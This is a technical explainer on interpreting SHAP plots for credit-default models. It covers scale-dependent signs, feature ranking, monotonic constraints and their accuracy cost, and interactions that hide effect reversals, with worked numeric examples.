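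This region is close to the feature's average, where being slightly high or low has too little effect to outweigh the effect of reduced uncertainty. When the typical risk is below 50%, values that raise the risk slightly can have negative SHAP values in probabilities, and when it is above 50%, values that lower the risk slightly can have positive ones. If β₀ is zero, the signs can still differ for some combinations of the two features.

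Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases for each of several settings. With standard deviations of 2 and 1, the signs disagreed in 6.45% of cases when the average log-odds was 0 and in 10.71% when it was 1. By symmetry, an average of −1 would give the same 10.71%. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, the signs almost never disagreed, because the curve relating log-odds to probability is nearly straight over such a short range.

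They also tested the yes-or-no decision a lender makes by applying a cutoff to the score. When the average log-odds was 0, the SHAP values for this decision differed in sign from those for the log-odds in 21.63% of cases. They recommend explaining the output the lender uses, which is the decision when accepting or rejecting loans and the probability when estimating default rates. These percentages come from a model with two normally distributed features, so they are not estimates for real credit data. But the disagreement comes from the curved conversion from log-odds to probability, which every classifier of this kind uses. The sign of a dot near zero therefore calls for caution on either scale, and a log-odds plot may not match a probability plot dot for dot.

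### Three meanings of a large effect

A feature's effect can be large on average, vary over a wide range or apply to many applicants, but one of these doesn't imply the others, as with the bankruptcy feature.

Suppose a model uses whether an applicant rents a home and whether a court has ordered them to repay a debt. The half of applicants who rent get a SHAP value of +0.2 for renting, and the rest get −0.2. The 5% with a court order get +2.0 for that feature, and the other 95% get about −0.105.

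| | Renting | Court order |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Largest absolute SHAP value | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Range, from lowest to highest | 0.40 | 2.11 |
| Share of applicants moved by more than 0.15 | 100% | 5% |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The two features tie in the default ranking, but sorting by largest absolute value puts the court order first, with a value ten times the other feature's. For an applicant who would otherwise have a 20% risk, a shift of 2.0 raises the risk to 65%, while 0.2 raises it to 23%.

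Both ways of ordering the features have weaknesses. Half of the court order's mean absolute value comes from the 95% of applicants who have no court order, because each of them is slightly safer than the average, which includes the 5% who have one. The maximum depends on a single applicant, so one data error can put a feature at the top. The share of applicants counted as affected depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.10 instead of 0.15, the court order would count as affecting everyone.

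Nohara and colleagues propose ranking features by the variance of their SHAP values, which gives more weight to large effects than the mean absolute value. They argue that this matches established practice. In a logistic regression whose features all have the same standard deviation, the variance ranks features in the same order as the absolute size of their coefficients. The mean absolute value gives the same order when the features are also normally distributed, because it is then always about 0.8 times the coefficient's size times the standard deviation, as Kumar and Chandran show. The two measures diverge for features with unusual distributions, such as the court order.

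The choice of scale, log-odds or probability, affects the size of SHAP values as well as their sign. In one of Kumar and Chandran's simulations, the first feature's total absolute SHAP value was 5 times the second's in log-odds and 6.41 times the second's in probabilities.

All of these measures depend on the applicants as well as the model. If utilisation has a coefficient of 0.02 and runs from 0% to 100% in a portfolio, its SHAP values have a range of 2.0. If the lender has already rejected everyone above 30%, their range is only 0.6. A short row can mean that the model gives the feature little weight, or that the feature hardly varies among the people in the plot.

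*Learning-From-Disagreement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) raises a different objection to ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value. A feature can rank first even if its high and low values both push predictions in the same direction, which makes its effect hard to summarise. The paper uses a weighted score that combines the mean absolute value with three measures of how closely the SHAP values follow the feature's own values, including the correlation between the two. The score favours features with a clear direction, which is useful for choosing what to examine first. But the weights come from preliminary work on one advertising dataset, and a feature with a large but irregular effect on default risk could rank lower even though a lender would need to examine it.

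## Monotonic and non-monotonic effects in the plot

A feature has one clear direction only if its effect is monotonic, meaning that the effect never changes direction as the feature rises and the other features stay fixed. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022) defines this formally for credit scoring. A feature's effect is increasing if raising that feature alone never lowers an applicant's predicted risk, and decreasing if doing so never raises it.

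Both definitions allow flat stretches, so they include threshold effects, in which the output stays level until the feature reaches a certain value and then jumps. A U-shaped effect is non-monotonic because the output falls and then rises. Each type of effect produces a different colour pattern in a row of the summary plot.

| Effect | Example | Colours from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Risk rises steadily with card utilisation | Blue, purple, red |
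| Decreasing | Risk falls steadily with income | Red, purple, blue |
| Threshold | Risk jumps when utilisation passes 60% | A pile of blue and purple dots, a gap, a pile of redder dots |
| U-shaped | Risk is highest for the youngest and oldest applicants | Purple, then blue and red mixed |
| Inverted U | Risk is highest for medium values | Blue and red mixed, then purple |

Suppose that utilisation affects the log-odds only by adding 1 when it exceeds 60%, and that 25% of applicants are above 60%. The dots for those applicants lie at +0.75 and the rest lie at −0.25, so an unused card and a card at 55% have the same SHAP value. A two-valued feature also produces two piles of dots, but each pile has only one colour. The patterns are clearest when the feature has no interactions, because interactions can also mix the colours.

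### A U-shaped effect of age

Suppose an additive model that predicts default divides applicants into three equally large age groups, whose members are all 25, all 45 or all 65. Age adds 0.9 to the log-odds of default for the 25- and 65-year-olds and nothing for the 45-year-olds. A 25- or 65-year-old therefore has about 2.5 times the odds of default of an otherwise identical 45-year-old.

Enouen and Liu write a feature's SHAP value as its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. An additive model with independent features has no interactions, so the SHAP value for age is the effect of age minus its average, 0.6.

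| Age | Effect on log-odds | SHAP value | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.9 | +0.3 | Blue |
| 45 | 0 | −0.6 | Purple |
| 65 | 0.9 | +0.3 | Red |

In the age row, two thirds of the dots are at +0.3, where blue (younger applicants) and red (older applicants) mix, and the remaining third are purple dots at −0.6. Someone who looks only for the red dots will find them on the right and correctly conclude that older applicants are riskier, but may easily infer, wrongly, that younger applicants are safer. The violin version hides the pattern completely because the average age is 45 on both sides, so both are purple.

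A single number, such as the correlation between age and its SHAP value, also fails to describe the direction of the effect. The three ages differ from their average by −20, 0 and +20. Multiplying these differences by the SHAP values gives −6, 0 and +6, which add up to zero, so the correlation is zero. A reader of a table of correlations might conclude that the effect of age has no direction worth reporting, although age moves every applicant's log-odds by at least 0.3.

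The correlation is exactly zero only because the groups are the same size. If 50% of applicants are 25, 30% are 45 and 20% are 65, the SHAP values become +0.27, −0.63 and +0.27, and the correlation is about −0.25. If the proportions of 25- and 65-year-olds are swapped, it is about +0.25. The same model would seem to favour older applicants in the first portfolio and younger applicants in the second. These correlations are more misleading than a zero because they look like real trends. Reporting the average SHAP value for each of several age bands avoids the problem.

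### From a row of dots to a curve

If a model uses age in years, a lender will want to know the age at which predicted risk stops falling and starts to rise. A row of the summary plot can't give this age, because the reader has to estimate ages from colours. That is hard when most ages fall in a small part of the range, as they do in a dataset of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan that many papers on default models use. According to *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, the cardholders' ages run from 21 to 79, but the median is 34 and three quarters are 41 or younger.

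If the colour scale runs from the lowest age to the highest, a 41-year-old is only about a third of the way from blue to red. A turning point at 34 would be 22% of the way along the scale and age 28 would be at 12%, so both would look blue. Purple marks people of about 50, not the bottom of the U, where a reader might expect it.

The row also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A straight-sided V and a smooth U both produce purple dots on the left and a mixture of blue and red dots farther right. The two rows differ mainly in how densely the dots lie at each position, which also depends on how many applicants there are of each age.

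A dependence plot solves both problems by plotting SHAP values against the feature's own values. In the age example, the dots would form three clusters, at +0.3, −0.6 and +0.3, from left to right. The guide to SHAP's *scatter plot* function shows such a plot for age in the census income model. A grey histogram along the bottom shows how many people are in each age range.

In that plot, people of the same age have different SHAP values. The guide explains that this vertical spread comes from interactions, and that without them the dots would follow the model's partial dependence curve exactly. An analyst can compute that curve without SHAP values:

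1. Set every applicant's age to 25 and leave the other features unchanged.
2. Run the model on these altered applicants and average the outputs.
3. Repeat this for other ages and join the averages with a line.

In the age example, the curve is 0.9 higher at 25 and 65 than at 45. The differences between ages are the same as in the dependence plot, and only the zero point differs.

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves use the same altered applicants but without averaging them, so each applicant has a separate line. In an additive model, these lines are parallel. In the invented default model with late payments and card utilisation, a late payer's line jumps by 1 when utilisation passes 60%, while other applicants' lines rise without a jump. The partial dependence curve jumps by 0.2, because 20% of applicants have a late payment. A reader who saw only the average would think every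 applicant's line had a small jump.

ICE curves are also the closest match to Chen and Ye's definition. An effect is monotonic only if no applicant's line changes direction, including the lines of applicants who are not in the dataset. Neither an average that always rises nor a row that runs neatly from blue to red guarantees this. But when features are correlated, partial dependence and ICE curves can involve unrealistic applicants, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

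The type of model limits the shapes these plots can show. Gaddamwar (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications*, drew dependence plots for a logistic regression that predicts which customers will leave a phone company. The numerical features gave straight lines, as they must in such a model, so Gaddamwar used the plots to check the direction of each effect, not to look for curves. A logistic regression that takes age as a single number could not fit the U. With three equal groups, the best straight line is nearly flat, so age would have a short row near zero and look unimportant.

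### Repayment codes in the Taiwan data

A bend in a row can also come from how a dataset codes categories as numbers. Each account in the Taiwan data has a repayment code for each of six months. Codes from 1 upwards give the number of months a payment is late. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the data, describes −1 as "pay duly" but gives no meaning for −2 or 0. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* includes both −2 and 0 in its list for September 2005. The last column of the table gives each code's place on a colour scale from the lowest code to the highest.

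| Code | Meaning | Accounts | Distance from blue to red |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | No consumption | 2,759 | 0% |
| −1 | Paid in full | 5,686 | 10% |
| 0 | Revolving credit (carrying a balance over) | 14,737 | 20% |
| 1 | One month late | 3,688 | 30% |
| 2 | Two months late | 2,667 | 40% |
| 3 | Three months late | 322 | 50% |
| 4 | Four months late | 76 | 60% |
| 5 to 8 | Five to eight months late | 65 | 70% to 100% |

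The codes from 1 upwards have a natural order, but −2, −1 and 0 describe different ways of using a card. Chen and Ye say they are unsure how default risk should change across these three codes. If customers with unused cards were riskier than those who paid in full, the bluest dots would lie to the right of slightly less blue ones, and the row would look non-monotonic. Swapping the codes −2 and −1 would remove this pattern without changing anything about the customers.

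The colours also don't show clearly how serious a code is. About 98.5% of accounts have codes between −2 and 2, so nearly all the dots are in the bluer 40% of the scale. Code 2, which means an account is two months behind and is a strong warning sign, would be a bluish purple. Cutting the scale off at the 5th and 95th percentiles would make the plot much easier to read, because code 2 would be fully red and code 0 purple.

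The codes also seem to be used differently from month to month. In September, 3,688 accounts have code 1. In August only 28 do, while 3,927 have code 2, and in April and May no account has code 1. A model therefore has almost no data on one-month delays in the earlier months, so the shape of its curve between 0 and 2 is unreliable for those months.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* avoids imposing a false order on the codes by giving each one a separate yes-or-no feature, a method known as one-hot encoding. A single row then can't show a non-monotonic effect, because each feature has only two values. A reader has to compare several rows to find out whether risk rises with each extra month of delay. The rare codes, like the bankruptcy feature, may rank too low to appear in the plot.

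### The cost of forcing effects to be monotonic

Lenders can prevent a feature's effect from changing direction by training the model with monotonic constraints. If a lender requires that XGBoost's output never decrease as utilisation rises, the algorithm rejects any split that would give the high-utilisation branch a lower output than the low-utilisation branch. It also limits the values of later leaves so they can't reverse this order. Each tree is then monotonic in utilisation, and so is their sum.

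In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much accuracy credit default models lose under monotonicity constraints. The benchmark covers five public datasets and three libraries for tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). For each combination of dataset and library, Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without, using the same training cases and range of settings, and compared them on the same test cases.

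The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Koklev also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default and 0 for no default), so lower is better. All losses in performance are relative, so a 1% loss would reduce an AUC of 0.80 to 0.792.

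| Dataset | Cases | Constrained features | AUC cost | Brier cost | AUC cost with reversed constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 1.05 million | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 4% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |

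The ordinary performance losses are averages over the three libraries, while the last column is for XGBoost alone. On Lending Club, a large set of peer-to-peer loans, the constraints barely reduced performance. On the Polish data, they did little harm to the ranking of firms but made the predicted probabilities much less accurate. A lender that only rejects the riskiest applicants might accept this, but one that sets interest rates from the probabilities probably should not.

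Koklev suggests that constraints hurt a model's performance when there are many of them relative to the number of cases. The Polish data fit this explanation, but five datasets are too few to rule out others. Some of the Polish constraints may be wrong for certain firms. One requires predicted risk to rise with the ratio of long-term liabilities to equity. A firm whose debts exceed its assets has negative equity, so its ratio is negative. The constraint prevents the model from rating this firm as riskier than an otherwise identical firm with a small positive ratio.

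As a check, Koklev reversed the constraints, for example by requiring risk to rise with income. XGBoost's average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and the average worsening of its Brier score rose from 3.0% to 11.0%. This suggests that the original directions were right on the whole, but the test can't confirm each one because it reverses all the constraints in a dataset together. On the Taiwan data, Koklev requires risk to rise with the credit limit, even though banks tend to give higher limits to customers they trust. If that direction is wrong, it could explain part of the 1.1% performance loss.

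The Taiwan constraints also depend on the coding. Koklev requires predicted risk to increase along the whole repayment scale, which ranks unused cards as the least risky, then cards paid in full, then revolving credit. Marital status also has an increasing constraint, with "others" coded 0, married 1 and single 2. The model must therefore treat "others" as no riskier than married people, although the only basis for that order is the numbering.

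Constraints on single features don't control how features compare with each other. The Give Me Some Credit data count payments 30 to 59 days late and payments 60 to 89 days late as separate features. Chen and Ye trained a neural additive model, which sums small neural networks that each take one feature. The predicted risk rose with both counts, but it rose faster for the shorter delays, so a borrower who was already 30 days late on a payment could get a better score by waiting another month. In a summary plot, both rows would run from blue to red, as expected. Chen and Ye removed the problem by adding a constraint on the two slopes.

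*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes the main benefit of monotonic credit scores as protection for borrowers, since reducing their exposure can't worsen their score. It also warns that monotonicity doesn't guarantee fairness, because a monotonic model can still make more errors for one group than for another, or give one group probabilities that are too high.

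### Noise or a real effect

Without monotonicity constraints, Koklev's partial dependence and ICE curves for XGBoost have dips for the September repayment code in the Taiwan data, where a longer delay lowers the predicted risk. The curves for credit scores in the Lending Club data have small wiggles. The constraints remove the dips and reduce the wiggles. Koklev calls the dips spurious, but the constraints would also remove real dips.

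Chen and Ye checked the data for the cause and found that the share of accounts that default rises from code 0 to code 3, then falls at code 4. They suggest two reasons. Lenders often sell late debts to collection agencies, whose aggressive methods may get some borrowers to pay. Also, people with bad records struggle to get credit, so those who still appear in the data may be unusual. Chen and Ye acknowledge that the dataset contains no information on either process.

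Chance is a simpler explanation for the moderate dip between codes 3 and 4, because only 322 accounts have code 3 and 76 have code 4. If the true default rate were 70% in both groups, the observed rates would still differ by 6 percentage points or more about 30% of the time.

If the dip is due to chance, learning it will worsen the model's predictions for new customers. If collection agencies cause the dip, accounts that are four months late do default less often, and a constrained model will overestimate their risk for as long as the agencies keep working the same way. A lender may still want the constraint, because a score that improves as a borrower falls further behind is hard to defend. But adding it for that reason is a policy decision, and the lender shouldn't describe it as removing noise.

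Performance on test data can't show whether the constrained or the unconstrained curve is right. Chen and Ye's neural additive model had an AUC of 78.9% without constraints and 79.2% with them, so the constraints didn't lower it. But only 141 of the 30,000 accounts were four or more months late in September, and errors on so few accounts hardly affect the AUC. The constraint keeps the curve from falling but doesn't make it rise where the data show no increase, so the constrained curve is almost flat above code 2, which Chen and Ye also consider wrong.

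Koklev advises against constraining age without supporting evidence, because its effect is often U-shaped. In the example with three equal groups, an increasing constraint would force the model to give 25-year-olds and 45-year-olds roughly the same effect, somewhere between 0 and 0.9. The model would then underestimate the risk of the young and overestimate that of the middle-aged, two groups that together make up two thirds of the applicants.

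The number of cases is therefore the first thing to check when a row looks non-monotonic, and the histogram under a dependence plot shows it. If there are enough cases, the analyst can compare default rates at the same feature values among borrowers who were not in the training data. A bend that also appears in those rates is unlikely to be an accident of training, though it may still come from how the feature is coded or how the lender selects and treats its customers. Small dips may go unnoticed in the summary plot. For example, the 76 accounts with code 4 would be purple dots among 30,000, next to the slightly bluer dots for code 3.

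## Interactions, and why a monotonic row does not prove a monotonic model

An interaction can make the model's output fall for some applicants as a feature rises, even when the feature's row runs neatly from blue to red and every dot is on the expected side of zero. The row therefore doesn't prove that the output rises with that feature for every applicant. However, if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, the feature's interventional SHAP value never falls either, provided the applicant's other features stay the same.

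### From a monotonic model to a monotonic SHAP value

Chen (2023) gives a short proof in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, with credit scoring as an example. Take two applicants who differ only in card utilisation, 50% for one and 70% for the other. Suppose the model's output never falls as utilisation rises, and start with a background sample of a single case.

1. An applicant's SHAP value for utilisation is a weighted average of changes in the output. Each change comes from replacing the background case's utilisation with the applicant's, while some of the other features have the applicant's values and the rest have the background case's.
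2. Before the replacement, the model has the same input for both applicants, so the output is the same too.
3. After the replacement, the two inputs differ only in utilisation, so the output for the 70% applicant is at least as high.
4. Every change is therefore at least as large for the 70% applicant. So is the weighted average, because all the weights are positive.

In symbols, the difference between the two SHAP values is

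$$\phi_i(x^*)-\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,\bigl[f(x_i^*, x_S, b)-f(x_i, x_S, b)\bigr]\ \ge 0$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_i^*$ are the lower and higher utilisation, and $w_S$ is the weight from the Shapley formula. The features in $S$ have the applicants' shared values $x_S$, and the rest have their values from the background case $b$.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this property demand monotonicity and points out that averaging over many background cases preserves it, so it holds for interventional SHAP in general. It can fail for conditional SHAP, where changing an applicant's utilisation also changes which cases fill in the unknown features.

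Some other attribution methods lack the property. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from a reference case to the case being explained. In Chen's example, the output is *x*₁*x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and the reference values are zeros. If *x*₂ = 1, raising *x*₁ from 1 to 3 raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75. The SHAP value of *x*₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.375, but its integrated gradient falls from 0.25 to about 0.19.

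The guarantee covers each feature separately, not comparisons between features. To discuss how to credit two kinds of payment delay, Chen uses a risk score that adds 0.2 for each payment more than two months late and 0.1 for each payment one to two months late, up to a maximum of 0.3. For an applicant with six long delays and one short one, compared with someone who has none, the SHAP values are 0.25 for the long delays and 0.05 for the short one. That is about 0.04 per long delay and 0.05 per short one, even though an extra long delay always adds at least as much to the score as an extra short one. Chen prefers integrated gradients for such comparisons, but that method needs gradients, so it doesn't work for tree models such as XGBoost.

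The guarantee also applies only to applicants who are otherwise identical, so the dots of applicants who differ in other ways can be out of colour order even when the model is monotonic. The output of the invented default model always rises with utilisation, yet applicant C's dot, at 80%, is to the left of applicant E's, at 70%. Mixed colours in a row therefore don't prove that an effect changes direction.

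### A row in perfect order from a model that changes direction

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have another loan, a fifth have no credit card, and the two facts are independent. For applicants with a card, another loan raises the model's output by 1. For applicants without a card, another loan lowers the output by 0.4, perhaps because the loan is the only evidence that they repay their debts. The table gives outputs in log-odds, relative to the safest group.

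| Group | Share of applicants | Output | SHAP value of other loan | SHAP value of no card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card, no other loan | 40% | 0 | −0.43 | −0.13 |
| Card and other loan | 40% | 1 | +0.43 | +0.01 |
| No card, no other loan | 10% | 1 | −0.08 | +0.52 |
| No card, but other loan | 10% | 0.6 | +0.08 | −0.04 |

The average output is 0.56 when neither feature is known, 0.92 when only the other loan is known, and 0.80 when only the missing card is known. For the last group, the SHAP value of the other loan is therefore ½ × (0.92 − 0.56) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.80) = 0.08.

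Another loan counts in favor of 20% of applicants, even though the row for other loans suggests that it always counts against an applicant. Every red dot in that row is to the right of zero, and every blue dot is to the left.

The missing decrease is in the credit card row. Among applicants without a card, those with another loan have a SHAP value that is 0.16 higher for the loan feature but 0.56 lower for the card feature, which gives the true change of −0.40. The colours in the card row are mixed, with blue dots at −0.13 and 0.01 and red dots at −0.04 and 0.52. This hints that something is wrong, but a reader can't trace it to the other loans because the plot doesn't connect an applicant's dots across rows.

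The reversal disappears because, with two independent features, the gap between red and blue dots is halfway between the feature's average effect on everyone and its effect on the group in question. Another loan raises the output by 0.72 on average, so the gap is (0.72 + 1)/2 = 0.86 for applicants with a card and (0.72 − 0.4)/2 = 0.16 for those without. The red dots stay to the right of the blue dots as long as the reversal is smaller than the average effect.

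Reversals in rare groups are the easiest to miss. The row can hide a reversal of up to 0.67 if a fifth of applicants have no card, and up to 0.98 if only 1% have none, which is almost as large as the effect on everyone else. ICE curves would reveal these applicants, but the partial dependence curve would not, because it shows only the average effect, a rise of 0.72.

Interactions among more features are even harder to see. SHAP splits each interaction equally among its features, so each row shows only a quarter of the effect of a four-feature interaction. Changing one of the four features can therefore alter the output mostly through the SHAP values of the other three.

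### When features multiply

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives a more extreme example, a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. If any feature is unknown, the average output is zero, because the unknown feature's average multiplies everything else. The whole output is therefore credited to whichever feature comes last in the order. Each of the *d* features comes last equally often, so each has a SHAP value of one *d*-th of the output, regardless of its value.

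If a model multiplies three features with values 10, 1 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each SHAP value is about 1.67. But raising the first feature by 1 would raise the output by only 0.5, while raising the third by 1 would raise it by 10. Every row of the summary plot would have dots in the same positions, with only the colours differing. Blue and red would mix on both sides of zero, because the direction of each feature's effect depends on the signs of the other two.

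Kumar and colleagues compare this with a method that splits the credit equally among all features that have any effect. Such a split would be unacceptable for a linear model whose coefficients clearly differ, and they argue that SHAP values are just as uninformative for the product. As with the models of Létoffé and colleagues, the objection holds for a reader who wants to know which feature to change. But an equal split is a reasonable way to explain how far the output is from its average, because setting any one of the three features to its average would bring the output to zero.

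The averages of zero make the example unusually severe. If the output is the product of two independent features that both average 1, the SHAP value of the first is (*x*₁ − 1)(*x*₂ + 1)/2. This value rises with *x*₁ whenever *x*₂ is above −1, but the output rises with *x*₁ only when *x*₂ is above 0. When *x*₂ is between −1 and 0, increasing *x*₁ therefore raises the SHAP value and lowers the output, as in the loan example.

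### An age plot that rises while the prediction falls

The same problem occurs in models trained on real data. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 100 shallow trees on a public dataset to predict heart disease. They describe a doctor who finds that a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. In the dependence plot, most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and the values reach zero at about 53. The doctor may conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk rises with age in general.

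SHAP values that rise with a feature across patients do not prove that the model's prediction rises when only that feature increases. Günther and colleagues plotted the SHAP values for age of the 50 patients most similar to one patient, and the values rose with age. But when they varied only that patient's age and ran the model again, the prediction fell as age increased.

A dependence plot for age shows one term of a sum, and the other terms can change with age too. Günther and colleagues suggest that exercise-induced angina, chest pain brought on by exertion, may be one of them. Among the similar patients who have angina, its SHAP value varies from 0.3 to 0.5, so that value must depend on other features. They don't establish that age is one of those features, and the fall in the prediction may have several sources. The model's output does show the fall directly.

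A single SHAP value can be even less representative. In a random forest with trees of unlimited depth, Günther and colleagues found patients of nearly the same age and with similar other features whose SHAP values for age had opposite signs.

### Additive models and models that are nearly additive

The doctor's conclusions would be correct for an additive model, where each SHAP value depends only on its own feature. Changing a patient's age would then change only the SHAP value for age, and the prediction would change by the same amount. Conversely, if every SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model must be additive, because the SHAP values and the base value add up to the output.

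Vertical spread in a dependence plot therefore means the plot may not match the effect of changing the feature, but it doesn't show whether that effect reverses for anyone. In the loan example, the points of each colour in the row for other loans form two piles. They would do so even if having another loan moved the prediction in the same direction for everyone, but by less for applicants without a card.

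Few models are exactly additive, so Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version for a region of similar cases. For each feature, they measure how much its SHAP value still varies among cases that share the same value of that feature. If this remaining variance averages no more than $\varepsilon$ for each of the $d$ features, there is an additive model $g$ whose mean squared difference from the original model $f$ satisfies

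$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X))^2\bigr]\le d^2\varepsilon$$

The function $g$ is the base value plus, for each feature, the average SHAP value among cases that have the same value of that feature. The difference between $f$ and $g$ is then a sum of $d$ remainders, one for each feature. Squaring this sum gives $d^2$ products, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average of each product is at most $\varepsilon$.

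In the loan example, the remaining variance is 0.0196 for each feature, so the bound is 4 × 0.0196 = 0.0784. The actual mean squared error is also 0.0784, or a typical error of 0.28. But the errors are uneven, at 0.14 for applicants with a card and 0.56 for those without. The additive approximation raises every applicant's output by 0.72 for another loan, including applicants whose output the original model lowers.

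The bound loosens as the number of features grows. With 20 features and a remaining standard deviation of only 0.05 for each, it allows a typical error of 1.0 in log-odds, enough to multiply the odds of default by 2.7. An error that large would require all 20 remainders to have the same sign for each applicant. If they were uncorrelated, the typical error would be about 0.22.

Günther and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the model's output is always within $\varepsilon$ of an additive model's, the remaining variance of each SHAP value is at most $4\varepsilon^2$. The condition has to hold for the artificial cases that SHAP creates as well as the real ones.

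As a simpler check, Enouen and Liu propose training an additive model on the same data. If it predicts as accurately as the original model, they consider SHAP explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. They also note that on tabular data, models with no interactions or only pairwise interactions are often as accurate as any other. This is encouraging for lenders, whose data are usually tabular.

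But an additive approximation can be accurate overall and still be wrong for a small group. In the loan example, the approximation explains about 65% of the variation in the output, so the check would detect the problem. If only 1% of applicants had no card, the approximation would explain about 98%, and the check would probably pass, even though another loan would still lower the output for that 1%.

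### Explanation cards and their error band

Günther and colleagues want model providers to do this checking and report the result with each explanation. Their explanation cards state in plain language which conclusions a reader can draw. One example card is for a loan applicant whom a decision tree rejected for having no savings. It advises saving 100 Deutschmarks and adds that the advice remains valid for larger savings, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

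The card for SHAP values adds an error band to the dependence plot. A provider would draw it as follows.

1. Find the 50 cases most similar to the one being explained, and plot their SHAP values for a feature such as age.
2. Fit a line through these dots to estimate how the feature affects the prediction.
3. For each of the 50 cases, vary the feature over the range found in the group, keep its other features fixed and record the prediction.
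4. Shift each of these 50 curves up or down until it passes through that case's own dot.
5. At each value of the feature, mark the highest and lowest curve with dotted lines.

The dots are a good guide to what happens when the feature changes if the band is narrow but not if it is wide, so the card should warn the reader about a wide band. The heart patient whose prediction fell with age has a wide band. In the loan example, the band would extend from −0.57 to 0.48 for applicants with no other loan and from −0.48 to 0.57 for those with one. Both a rise and a fall would fit inside the band, so a reader would know not to trust the neat order of the dots.

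The band is useful because it comes from changing the feature and running the model, so it addresses the question most readers have in mind. But it covers only the 50 selected cases, so it could miss a rarer kind of patient, and those cases may not be very similar. On one of the heart disease cards, the "local" region includes men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol readings from 157 to 325 mg/dl. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the cards reduce misreadings.

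### Separating main effects from interactions

The error band warns of interactions but doesn't identify the features involved. For that purpose, Lundberg and colleagues defined SHAP interaction values in their 2018 paper. For two different features $i$ and $j$,

$$\Phi_{i,j}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{S} v_S\,\bigl(f_{Sij}-f_{Si}-f_{Sj}+f_{S}\bigr)$$

$$v_S=\frac{s!\,(M-2-s)!}{(M-1)!}$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ without $i$ and $j$, and $s$ is the number of features in $S$. $f_S$ is the average output when only the features in $S$ are known, and adding $i$, $j$ or both to the subscript means that those features are known too. The term in brackets measures how much the effect of learning both features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The weights $v_S$ add up to 1, so the formula averages this term over all sets and gives half to each feature. The full interaction is therefore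 $\Phi_{i,j}+\Phi_{j,i}$. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its interaction values with all the other features.

For applicant E, the late payer with 70% utilisation, the four average outputs were −0.85, 0.55, −0.10 and 1.90. The interaction is therefore 1.90 − 0.55 + 0.10 − 0.85 = 0.60, and each feature gets 0.30. That leaves main effects of 1.40 for the late payment and 0.75 for utilisation, which are larger than the 1.20 and 0.60 from the formula's additive part. A late payment makes the extra point more likely even when utilisation is unknown, and its main effect includes the resulting average increase in output.

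In the example with other loans, the main effect of another loan is +0.36 for everyone who has one and −0.36 for everyone else. Among applicants without a card, its interaction value falls from +0.28 without another loan to −0.28 with one. The true effect on these applicants is the change in the main effect, +0.72, plus the changes in both halves of the interaction, −0.56 each, for a total of −0.40. Leaving out the credit card's half gives +0.16, the same misleading figure as in the summary plot.

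For tree models, computing SHAP interaction values instead of ordinary SHAP values multiplies the computing time by the number of features, because the algorithm runs once for each feature. For the kidney disease dataset, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that a method that works for any model would take almost two days of processor time to compute ordinary SHAP values and more than three years to compute interaction values.

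### Blood pressure and age

The mortality models trained on the NHANES I health survey contain a clear interaction between systolic blood pressure and age. In the 2019 model, people with a reading of 180 mmHg have SHAP values for blood pressure between 0.2 and 0.6. These values are in units of log hazard, where the hazard is the rate of death at a given time, so the same reading multiplies the predicted rate by about 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the person.

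Lundberg and colleagues coloured the dots in the dependence plot by age and found that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people. Colouring is a quick way to find a likely cause of vertical spread, but confirming it requires interaction values. In the 2018 model, the main effect of blood pressure has very little vertical spread, and the interaction with age accounts for most of the spread in the original plot. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that high blood pressure is less surprising in older people, or that it takes years to cause fatal complications. The plots can't distinguish between these explanations, because they describe the model and not the disease.

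Age also interacts with sex. Men have a higher predicted risk than women at every age, by about 0.6 on average, which is the same increase as seven extra years of age. The row for sex therefore has one colour on each side of zero, with some spread within each. Interaction values show that the gap changes with age and is largest at 60. The summary plot shows the direction of the effect correctly, but not how its size varies with age.

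### What pairwise values leave out

An interaction value is itself an average. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the interaction between two features can vary a great deal with the values of the others. For example, another loan might count in favor of young applicants without a card but not older ones. An interaction value for loans and cards would average over these differences by age.

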